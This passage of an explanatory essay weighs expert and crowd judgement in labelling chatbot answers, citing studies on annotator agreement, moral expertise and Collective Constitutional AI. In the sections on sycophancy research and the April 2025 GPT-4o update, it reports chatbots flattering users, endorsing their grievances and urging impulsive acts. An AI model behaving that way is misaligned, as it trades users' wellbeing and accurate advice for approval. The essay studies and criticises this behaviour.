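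The cause is unclear. The models may favour the same qualities in an answer as the crowd, perhaps because developers trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no data to test this. Or the crowdworkers may have been more consistent with one another, which would make their majority easier to match. A developer who reports that an automatic judge agrees with humans should also report who those humans were.

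Despite these disagreements, the expert and crowd labels ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. Jha argues that this was partly luck. Replacing the experts with the crowd changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. That pair had a 38% chance of swapping places. The chance that at least one of the six models would change rank was 28%. It would be 86% for ten models spread evenly over the same range, and almost 100% for twenty.

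Changing the judges would therefore almost certainly reorder some neighbouring models on a leaderboard as long as Arena's, which has 427 models. This matters to a company that wants to advertise first place, but much less to someone who only wants to avoid a bad model.

Reward models learn from labels on individual pairs, so differences in those labels could affect them even if the ranking of whole models stays stable. Jha did not train any reward models, so the study can't show how much a lasting difference in taste between experts and crowdworkers would affect one.

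### What the disagreements were about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the reasons behind disagreements in MultiPref. They found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in about 39% of pairs, after leaving out cases where everybody had at most a slight preference. The researchers then read a sample of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

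| Likely cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% |
| Formatting | 20% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% |

Some disagreements were about length, and others were about whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request. In a typical disagreement about length, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

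Errors played a part in only 14% of the disagreements, whereas Arena's researchers named mistakes and missed errors as the main reason for the gap between users and experts. Both findings could be right. Experts differ in how much detail they like, just as users do, so taste lowers agreement among experts as well as between users and experts. Missed errors mostly lower agreement between users and experts, because experts who check the facts tend to find the same errors. MultiPref could help test this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues analysed all four annotators together without looking for different causes of disagreement among experts and crowdworkers.

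They also trained reward models on the majority's choices. When the annotators agreed, the model gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average. The figure was about the same when they disagreed, and still 66% when most of them had called a tie. If three annotators prefer a short answer and one prefers a long one, the majority label leaves out the dissenting vote, so a model trained only on that label can't learn from it.

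### Professional and lay judgements of writing

For writing, the evidence that experts and crowds disagree is less direct. The reward model that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained on professional edits agreed with professional writers 66% of the time but predicted Arena voters' choices no better than chance. This suggests that editors and voters look for different things, but the professionals didn't judge the Arena pairs, so the reward model may be at fault instead.

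Disagreement between professionals and other readers is easier to interpret if the professionals share a standard. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers read passages of about 400 words, some from *New Yorker* fiction and others from language models. Usually three writers read each passage and marked whether short expressions made sense, fitted the context and were original.

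Their close reading picked up things that an automatic measure missed. A passage by GPT-5 described "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The measure rated the phrase as highly novel because its sequence of words is rare, but the study lists it among expressions that don't fit their context. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for rarity did not count as creative, while some common phrases were judged creative because of where they appeared.

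The writers agreed only slightly more than they would have if they had each picked the same share of expressions at random. Their kappa was 0.78 for originality and 0.72 for fitting the context, but Saakyan and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement is always 50% on a yes-or-no question. They chose it because the writers called only 7% of expressions original and 8% unsuitable, and the usual versions can be misleading for such rare labels. Two writers who each picked 7% of expressions at random would agree 87% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.74 on this version. For unsuitable expressions, picking 8% at random gives 0.71.

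These figures are weak evidence that professionals share a standard for individual phrases, even though the raters could explain their choices. Professionals may agree more about whole passages. Since only professionals did the rating, the study can't show whether other readers would have enjoyed the phrase about embarrassed chairs.

### Emotional support

The gap between experts and crowds is clearer for emotional support. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers rated the conversations, using 21 measures in total. Because the supporters were people, the results apply to AI answers only indirectly.

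The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with a median kappa of 0.58. The median kappa between the crowd and the experts was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the 21 published values have a median of 0.33.) This comparison favoured the crowd because it used the middle rating of the three experts, which is steadier than one expert's rating.

Whether the experts agreed more with one another than with the crowd depended on the question. Pairs of experts had kappas of 0.51 to 0.62 on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, while the kappa between the crowd and the experts was only 0.20. The crowd agreed with the experts better (0.70) than the experts agreed with one another (0.35 to 0.56) on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern.

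The crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. In one conversation, the experts considered a supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", dismissive. Four crowdworkers interpreted it in four ways, as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, showing understanding, and dismissing their emotions. Even after an hour of training, the crowdworkers in one of the datasets fell short of the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may give people credit for good intentions, though the crowdworkers may also have put in less effort.

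However, in one dataset that included ratings from the people who had asked for support, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did on six of nine measures, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have given high ratings out of politeness, which would exaggerate their agreement. Still, a person's own answer is hard to dismiss when the question is whether a reply made them feel understood. An expert who disagrees may be judging something else, such as whether the reply follows a theory of good support.

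### Whether readers notice when a chatbot takes their side

A chatbot is sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *What Users Cannot See* tests whether ordinary readers notice endorsing, the paper's term for one form of sycophancy, in which the chatbot accepts the user's account of what happened or who is to blame. GPT-5.6 answered nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The friend's answers accepted the user's account 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's.

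Two raters from a university counselling programme then judged 60 of the answers, and 94 American adults judged those and 30 more, with about three people per answer:

| Behaviour | Lay average with expert average (kappa) | Expert with expert (kappa) | Cases that the lay majority caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing the user | 0.53 | 0.80 | 86% |
| Offering another view of the problem | 0.51 | 0.69 | 67% |
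| Endorsing the user's view | 0.41 | 0.40 | 60% |

The last column counts only behaviour that both experts found. For endorsing, the lay majority caught 18 of 30 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so it isn't certain that lay raters miss endorsing more often than they miss a new point of view. Averaged lay ratings of endorsing agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Averaging helped, because individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another (an ICC of 0.08).

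The lay raters found the three kinds of answer about equally helpful, at 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on such ratings would do little to discourage or encourage endorsing. But the raters were reading about strangers' problems, and someone with a grievance of their own might well prefer the answer that takes their side. They might sometimes be right to, since people do get treated unfairly.

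### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI had to choose between users' approval and its own testers' doubts when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company now believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

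Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests and an A/B test generally looked good. The A/B test compared the clicks, preferences and usage of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some in-house testers who talked with the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

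The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

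OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. Testers' impressions can be enough to block one. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, let volunteers try the model before launch.

This episode doesn't clearly show that the experts were right and the public was wrong. The testers sensed a problem but didn't identify it as sycophancy. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, not psychiatrists or other outside specialists. Several changes went out together, so the account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI gives no figures for the A/B test, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. User feedback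 also helped alert the company after the launch, so the public supplied evidence both for and against the update.

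## Arguments for and against giving experts more authority

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI let its testers' doubts block a launch even when users liked the new model. A developer faces the same choice with individual labels whenever an expert panel and a pool of voters prefer different answers. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, describe two reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with. An airline passenger accepts the pilot's decision because the pilot probably knows better. People whose candidate lost an election accept the result because the procedure was fair, even if they still think the country chose badly. Cardiologists may well know better than the public how often strokes happen, but the public did not elect them to decide how much people should fear strokes.

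### What experts can see and explain

The simplest argument for giving experts more authority is that some errors are visible only to people with the right training, and judges can't penalise errors they don't see. Suppose a chatbot suggests ibuprofen for the bruises of a user's 82-year-old mother, who takes a blood thinner. The combination makes serious bleeding more likely, but many voters would see only a practical tip. On this argument, the expert's label should override the vote where such errors are likely.

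But part of the experts' advantage may come from time and effort. The Berkeley students who rejudged Arena's comparisons weren't specialists in most of what they read, but they were told to check the facts. A developer could give ordinary users the same instructions and pay them for a few minutes' work for less than a pharmacist charges. The argument for experts also applies only to the part of a label that depends on spotting an error, which is usually a matter of fact. A pharmacist who spots the ibuprofen error has no special authority to reject another answer for being too chatty.

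A related argument for giving experts more authority is that their judgement should be a better guide to how advice turns out than users' satisfaction. Users often vote as soon as they have read an answer, before they have acted on it, but whether the advice was good may depend on what happens weeks later. Experts who have followed many similar cases know how those cases tend to end.

This holds for predictions in fields where experts find out what happened. A surgeon learns which patients came back with an infection, but a therapist may never hear from a client who quit after one session, and can be wrong for years about why people leave. Developers could also ask users again after a month, although the people harmed by the advice may be the least likely to reply. Even a perfect prediction doesn't settle questions of value. A doctor may correctly predict that stopping the pills will raise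 the mother's risk of a stroke, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to decide that she must not take that risk.

Experts can also usually explain why an answer is bad. Other people can check the explanation, and a judgement that survives checking deserves more trust than an unexplained vote. This works well for facts, since anyone can look up whether two drugs interact, but less well for skill. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, base their account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words. Editors who improve a sentence but can't name the rule seem to have such knowledge. On questions of value, other people may understand an expert's reasons and still weigh them differently. Preference pairs don't record reasons, so a developer who relies on this argument also has to collect the experts' reasons in writing.

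The last argument for experts rests on professional duty. A doctor has to put her patients' interests first and can lose her licence if she doesn't, while a stranger on a voting site has no such duty. If this duty makes people judge more carefully and less selfishly, developers should prefer the doctor's labels. But a doctor who labels answers for an AI company isn't treating anyone. The company pays her and writes her instructions, and she will never meet the person who follows the advice, whereas voters often needed the advice they are judging.

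Only part of this argument holds up. Professions have worked out norms for hard situations, such as explaining the risks of a treatment before asking for consent, and those norms do bear on questions of value. One norm is that a competent patient may refuse treatment, so a conscientious doctor would sometimes have to mark down an answer that pushed the patient towards the doctor's own preferred choice.

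### When errors cancel

The best-known argument for large numbers of voters comes from a jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. It assumes that the members are competent, meaning each is right more than half the time, and independent in the simple sense that one member's mistake gives no clue about whether another also made one.

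If three judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90%. The same sum for larger groups has more terms but works the same way:

| Number of judges | Each is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | about 90% |
| 41 | 60% | about 90% |
| 1,001 | 48% | about 10% |

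On average, 24.6 of the 41 voters will be right, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. A majority needs 21 votes, so the majority will be wrong only about one time in ten. This is an argument for votes, because 41 clicks from people already using a product cost far less than three opinions from specialists.

Each of the 1,001 voters is right about 48% of the time. On average about 480 of them are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. A correct majority needs 501, so the majority is usually wrong. Adding more voters makes the result worse, because chance is less likely to outweigh their slight tendency to err. A developer who doesn't know whether users are right 52% or 48% of the time about drug interactions therefore doesn't know whether a million votes would help or hurt.

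Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but 72% of the time on the 70% of questions where nothing is misleading, and only 32% of the time on the other 30%, where the wrong answer is longer and more confidently worded. A majority vote of 41 such voters is right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. It therefore reaches the right answer about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for independent voters, and increasing the number of voters to a million would not improve this.

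*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the two conditions, independence and competence, are in basic tension, and the example gives an idea of why. Voters are competent on average across all the questions, but their errors are correlated. The errors may well be independent if we consider only the misleading questions, but voters are not competent on those.

Experts can also make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose doctors who are each right 80% of the time all follow a guideline that is wrong on 15% of questions. On the other questions, each doctor is right 94% of the time. A majority vote of three such doctors is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for independent doctors, and adding more doctors like them cannot raise accuracy above 85%. A pharmacist, a nurse or even a careful patient who learned from another source could improve the vote more than a fourth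 doctor would.

Schuster and Kilov discuss how far the theorem applies to training AI systems on crowd labels. A face-recognition system can learn from crowdworkers' labels on clear photographs and then recognise the same people in blurry ones that the workers themselves couldn't identify. Researchers can confirm this with photographs of people they can already identify. But if most of the workers had never seen Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, they would label even clear pictures of him wrongly, and more labels wouldn't help. A disputed moral question may resemble the blurry photograph of a familiar face or the clear photograph of an unfamiliar one, and nobody can independently check which.

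Votes are useful on questions of fact because individual errors cancel out, provided most voters are right more often than wrong and nothing biases them all in the same direction. For the parts of skill that depend on readers, such as clarity, a vote is closer to a survey than to a jury. For values, Condorcet's jury theorem applies only if one option is correct regardless of what people want. If no option is, a large vote measures what people want, and somebody still has to argue that this should decide the question.

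### Interests, consent and social position

People usually know more about their own lives than anyone else does. A daughter asking about her mother, for example, knows how her mother reacts to being told what to do, how far away the hospital is and why she asked the question. If a good answer is one that serves the person who asked, that person should be the best judge of it.

This argument is persuasive about whether an explanation was clear, and about values that concern only the voter's own life. Flattery is a counterexample, since people can enjoy an answer that harms them. The voter is also not always the person affected. When the daughter votes on an answer about her mother's pills, her mother is the one who takes them or stops. The reward model then combines the daughter's vote with those of thousands of strangers to score answers for other families as well, and her knowledge of her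 own mother helps those families very little.

Another argument for giving the public authority is based on consent and doesn't depend on the public being right. Decisions that affect everyone and divide reasonable people need a procedure that everyone has some good reason to accept. Leaving them to a panel that a company hired in private doesn't meet that standard, so experts, however wise, shouldn't settle questions of value for everyone else.

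But votes on a chatbot's answers don't amount to consent either. Schuster and Kilov imagine a public divided over whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for an organ. A referendum after a public debate would give the losing side a reason to accept the result. Suppose that researchers instead asked people about many individual transplant cases and trained an AI system on the answers. The participants wouldn't know beforehand what policy their answers would produce, couldn't trace their influence on it afterwards, and wouldn't have debated it with one another. Schuster and Kilov extend the objection to RLHF, because the people who compare answers don't know what the system will learn from their choices.

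This standard is very hard to meet if taken strictly. On one version that Schuster and Kilov consider, a method fails if even one affected person has no good reason to accept it. They are also mainly concerned with systems that people can't easily avoid, such as those that allocate organs or screen job applicants. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can use another, at least while the available chatbots differ. The argument from consent therefore weakens experts' claim to decide questions of value without giving that claim to the users who happen to vote. It gives developers a reason to ask people more deliberately, as public consultations try to do.

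Another argument against giving experts more authority is that they may agree for reasons other than knowledge. Members of a profession tend to share training, an income bracket and colleagues whose respect they want, and they may mistake the agreement this produces for knowledge. They can then present a value judgement as a technical finding, perhaps without noticing. For example, a doctor may mark "the benefit outweighs the danger" as simply correct, and people outside medicine will hesitate to object because the claim looks medical.

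Voters have a social position too, and on some platforms most of them seem to be English speakers interested in technology. Professions are also less uniform than the argument assumes. The three psychiatrists, for example, couldn't agree on disclaimers. Suspicion of experts is most justified about values and about matters of style that a profession has turned into rules. Written criteria help with both, because outsiders such as a patients' group can read them and object.

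### Whether anyone is an expert on right and wrong

If some people are experts on morality, as doctors are on medicine, a developer could hire them to judge questions of value. The developer could then avoid much of the argument about consent, or at least justify the experts' authority by their expertise, as we do with pilots. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether moral expertise exists.

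Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) challenged several leading mid-twentieth-century British philosophers who thought their subject offered no guidance on how to live. Singer notes that good intentions aren't enough when values conflict. For example, someone overpaid by a rich person could point out the mistake, or keep quiet and donate the extra to feed the hungry. Choosing well is difficult because it takes information, an ability to judge which information matters, some way of combining it with moral principles, and an alertness to one's own bias. Someone with a knowledge of moral concepts and arguments and plenty of time should therefore reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone with neither.

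Singer considers an objection from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring. In Ryle's view, people can't forget the difference the way they forget a date, so an honest person isn't an expert in anything. Singer replies that this is plausible for simple honesty but not for cases where honesty and charity conflict, since many people who cared deeply have done terrible things.

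In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, a retrospective lecture, Singer (2015) compared the philosopher's work to marking student essays, where a teacher grades the argument and not whether the conclusion is agreeable. Much of Singer's own work tries to show that common beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most don't condemn those who fail to give a similar sum to save a child in a poor country. Singer acknowledges that readers can respond by giving more to charity or by deciding that leaving the child in the pond isn't wrong after all. Hardly anyone would choose the second, but showing that the beliefs conflict doesn't settle which one to drop. This suggests that philosophers could be very useful for finding contradictions in the labels used to train a reward model,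 but that resolving those contradictions is a separate job.

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, argues that moral philosophers should be more reliable than most people on moral questions. People who face a serious decision often put it off so that they can read, think and talk to others, and they expect to judge better afterwards. Lohmar then imagines an ordinary person who wonders how much to give to charity and already knows all the relevant facts about charities. She gets more time to think, then access to what others have written and the skill to assess it, and finally a group of critics who challenge her view until it holds up. If each step makes her more reliable, the same should be true of moral philosophers, who have had all of these advantages. Lohmar doesn't claim that they are as reliable as doctors or engineers.

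The steps do seem like improvements. But while patients' recoveries can show that a doctor's extra training helped, there is no comparable record for moral judgements. In Schuster and Kilov's example, two dermatologists who disagree about a mole can have it biopsied, but two ethicists who disagree about a patient's refusal of treatment have no such test. It is also unclear how an outsider would tell which ethicist is better. This was a problem for an early program called MedEthEx. A medical ethicist rated how far each possible action in a case satisfied or violated four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and marked the right action. The program then looked for a rule that explained all the marks. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and its output approximated one person's advice.

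Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several of the usual arguments against moral expertise, including those from disagreement and from the difficulty of identifying the experts. Archard argues instead that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the precepts that ordinary people know and live by. If so, philosophers start from precepts that everyone has. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, disputes this argument. One answer to it, found in Singer's original article, is that people who share the same precepts can still apply them badly when the precepts conflict.

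Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise in developing a full set of moral judgements, but thinks they shouldn't want other people to defer to it, for reasons of autonomy and democracy. Deferring means adopting a view because an expert holds it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. People readily do this with weather forecasts, but it sounds much stranger to give a philosopher's word as one's only ground for saying that eating meat is wrong. Perhaps that is because we expect people to understand why an act is wrong as well as to avoid it. A defender of moral deference can answer that when a mistake would hurt somebody else, preventing the harm matters more than whether the person acting understands why the act is wrong.

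Lohmar suggests a middle course of treating the expert's view as evidence and weighing it with one's own, and thinks that simply ignoring it would be irresponsible. But people can only weigh a view they know about. When a reward model has learned ethicists' verdicts, the chatbot's users get advice that already contains those verdicts, with no sign of who held them or why. A chatbot that explains the considerations on both sides leaves users more room to judge for themselves than one that just gives the verdict.

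### Experiments on philosophers' judgements

If philosophers have better moral judgement, irrelevant details should affect them less than they affect other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by presenting moral puzzles in different orders, and found that the order changed philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. They then ran a study in which any benefit of expertise was more likely to appear. That later paper, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

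Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In the other version, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path (Push) or by dropping a person there through a trapdoor (Drop). Participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or Drop. The order also affected how many of them gave the two cases the same rating:

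| Group and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics professors, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethics professors shifted the most, but this comparison included only 99 of them and the researchers tested many subgroups, so the difference from other philosophers may be due to chance. The researchers found no group of philosophers who shifted less, even among those who knew the trolley problem well, claimed expertise on it or said they already had a stable opinion. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds and were told to consider other versions and descriptions of the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but order affected them just as much.

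Wording had an even larger effect. In another problem, a disease threatens 800 people, and one programme saves 200 for certain while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the description gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% chose it when the description gave the number who would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

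In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers endorsed a general principle about them, but in the larger study it did not. So there is better evidence that order affects philosophers' judgements about cases than that it affects which principles they endorse.

Most of the comparison group had doctorates, so the study doesn't compare philosophers with the general public. Participants also typically spent only a minute or two on each case, whereas Singer's argument is about people with ample time to gather information and test arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite other research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Philosophers may well be good at evaluating arguments even if their quick judgements are unexceptional.

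Choosing between two answers on a screen is much more like the experiment than like writing a paper, so preference pairs from ethicists may capture the part of their judgement that training improves least. Developers could at least measure how much order and wording affect the ethicists' labels by using the consistency check that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for annotators.

### When readers prefer a chatbot's moral advice

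Another way to test moral expertise is to ask readers whose advice is better. In a study by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and saw no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language, which could explain part of its lead.

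In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a quick reader may reject an answer that Appiah had good reasons to give after long thought. This is a fair worry, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern, because people with more relevant training don't clearly favour Appiah either. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked academics and clergy, business students and laypeople to choose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing which was which. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example to make the styles more alike. Laypeople preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, the academics and clergy 55.5% and the students 51.3%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant, and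 just 11 academics and clergy took part in this comparison.

In a larger experiment with 642 laypeople, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew. When asked in advance whom they would rather hear from, participants chose the AI for 27.4% of dilemmas. Those who read both pieces of advice chose the AI's 46.8% of the time when the sources were labelled and 53.7% of the time when they were not. The advice was the same in both cases, so the labels reduced the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

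None of these ratings can show that advice is right. The readers weren't living with the dilemma and never learned how things turned out, and they judged the substance and the writing together, as Meincke and colleagues point out. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that raters also scored GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to style. If raters reward warm and confident prose, a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to reward it too, and chatbots trained with that model will score higher without giving better advice.

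Resemblance to experts doesn't prove quality either. In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored chatbots on research-ethics cases by how closely their text matched an expert's opinion, partly by counting shared words and phrases. A model that reached a better conclusion in different words could lose points. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. A reward model also predicts people's judgements, so its accuracy on held-out labels can't show whether the judges, expert or not, were right.

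### Facts for experts, values for the public

A natural compromise is to let experts settle the facts and the public settle the values. An invented case shows how it might work. The daughter adds that her mother hit her head in the last fall but seems fine, and the chatbot has to decide whether to urge a trip to the emergency department. Let p be the chance that the mother has a bleed in her brain, L the harm of leaving a bleed untreated, and C the harm of a trip that turns out to be unnecessary. Urging the trip does less expected harm when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or in other words when:

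p > C / (C + L)

Doctors would estimate p, the risk of a bleed, and the public would judge how bad an untreated bleed (L) is compared with a wasted trip (C). If people think the bleed is 100 times as bad, the chatbot should urge the trip whenever p is above about 1%. If they think it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 4.8%. If doctors put the risk at 2%, the chatbot would therefore urge the trip under the first view but not the second, even though both rely on the same medical estimate.

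This is better than an argument in which both sides only say that the risk is or isn't "worth it". But the two jobs soon overlap. To compare L with C, people need to know what a night in a crowded emergency department can do to a frail 82-year-old, and how often a small bleed heals by itself. A voter who pictures two dull hours in a waiting room will set C too low. The doctors have to supply those facts, and which ones they mention, and how vividly, will influence the answer.

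Values also affect the estimate of p. The doctors must decide which bleeds are serious enough to count, which earlier patients resemble the mother, and whether a small study is good enough to rely on. A doctor who dreads missing a bleed will accept weaker evidence of danger than one who dreads frightening old people for nothing. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which philosophers of science call inductive risk.

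Ordinary preference labels make it harder still to separate experts' factual judgements from their values. A doctor who prefers "go to the emergency department now" to "watch her closely tonight" may think the risk is high, or may think that even a tiny risk justifies the trip. The preference pair is the same in both cases. A reward model fitted to such pairs learns a threshold for recommending emergency care that nobody openly chose, and applies it to people who live an hour from a hospital or who will have to pay for the visit.

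So the compromise is a useful way to ask questions, but it can't strictly divide authority. A developer can ask doctors for the risk as a range, what they counted and why, and separately ask patients and families which trade-offs they would accept. Each group then needs to see the other's answer. With a threshold of 1%, about 99 of every 100 people right at the threshold would make the trip and have no bleed. Some families might want a higher threshold after hearing that, and some doctors might lower theirs after learning how many families would gladly go anyway.

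## Using public input to set and check the values

A developer who wants patients and families to judge trade-offs needs a way to ask them and to turn their answers into a form usable in training. Researchers have asked the public to vote on general rules, rank particular answers and judge which of two values is wiser. One team instead let developers choose whose existing labels should count.

### Collective Constitutional AI

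Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model does much of the judging. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and the language model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. These picks replace human preference labels. Whoever writes the constitution therefore has a lot of influence over how Claude answers.

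In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write a constitution for an AI chatbot. The team, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes on how the chatbot should behave. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which cut the 1,127 submissions to 275.

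The team didn't simply keep the most popular statements. Polis sorted the voters by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. Each statement's score, called group-aware consensus, was the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Suppose 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with one statement, and 86% of each group agrees with another. The first statement has more support overall (89% against 86%) but scores 0.69, while the second scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second would be included. The team chose that cut-off because it yielded 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The team then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

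The final list had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Anthropic's version discouraged medical advice. The organisers had offered participants a statement against acting as if giving official professional advice, but the public constitution contains no such principle. A model trained on it might be more likely to answer the daughter's question about her mother's blood thinner.

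The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories of a standard bias test. When human raters compared the models for harm, the models' scores differed by 22 points, enough for one model to win about 53% of comparisons. But this measure is called "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it isn't clear which model the raters found less harmful.

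The model trained on public input matched Americans' political opinions less well, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. The participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model claimed to have no view. But the public model refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". People who voted for that rule may have been thinking of threats, not requests for ghost stories. The researchers wrote their prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differed. They also had no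 direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, a question that *C3AI* (2025) describes as not yet investigated.

The public constitution favours both the answer that most respects human autonomy and the answer least likely to cause harm. Urging the mother to keep taking her pills might satisfy one principle and violate the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts. Participants voted on one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, but neither got enough agreement across the two groups to be included in the constitution. The procedure identified principles that people agreed on, but it did not settle which should take priority, and the difficult decisions in the daughter's case depend on that.

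### OpenAI's check on its Model Spec

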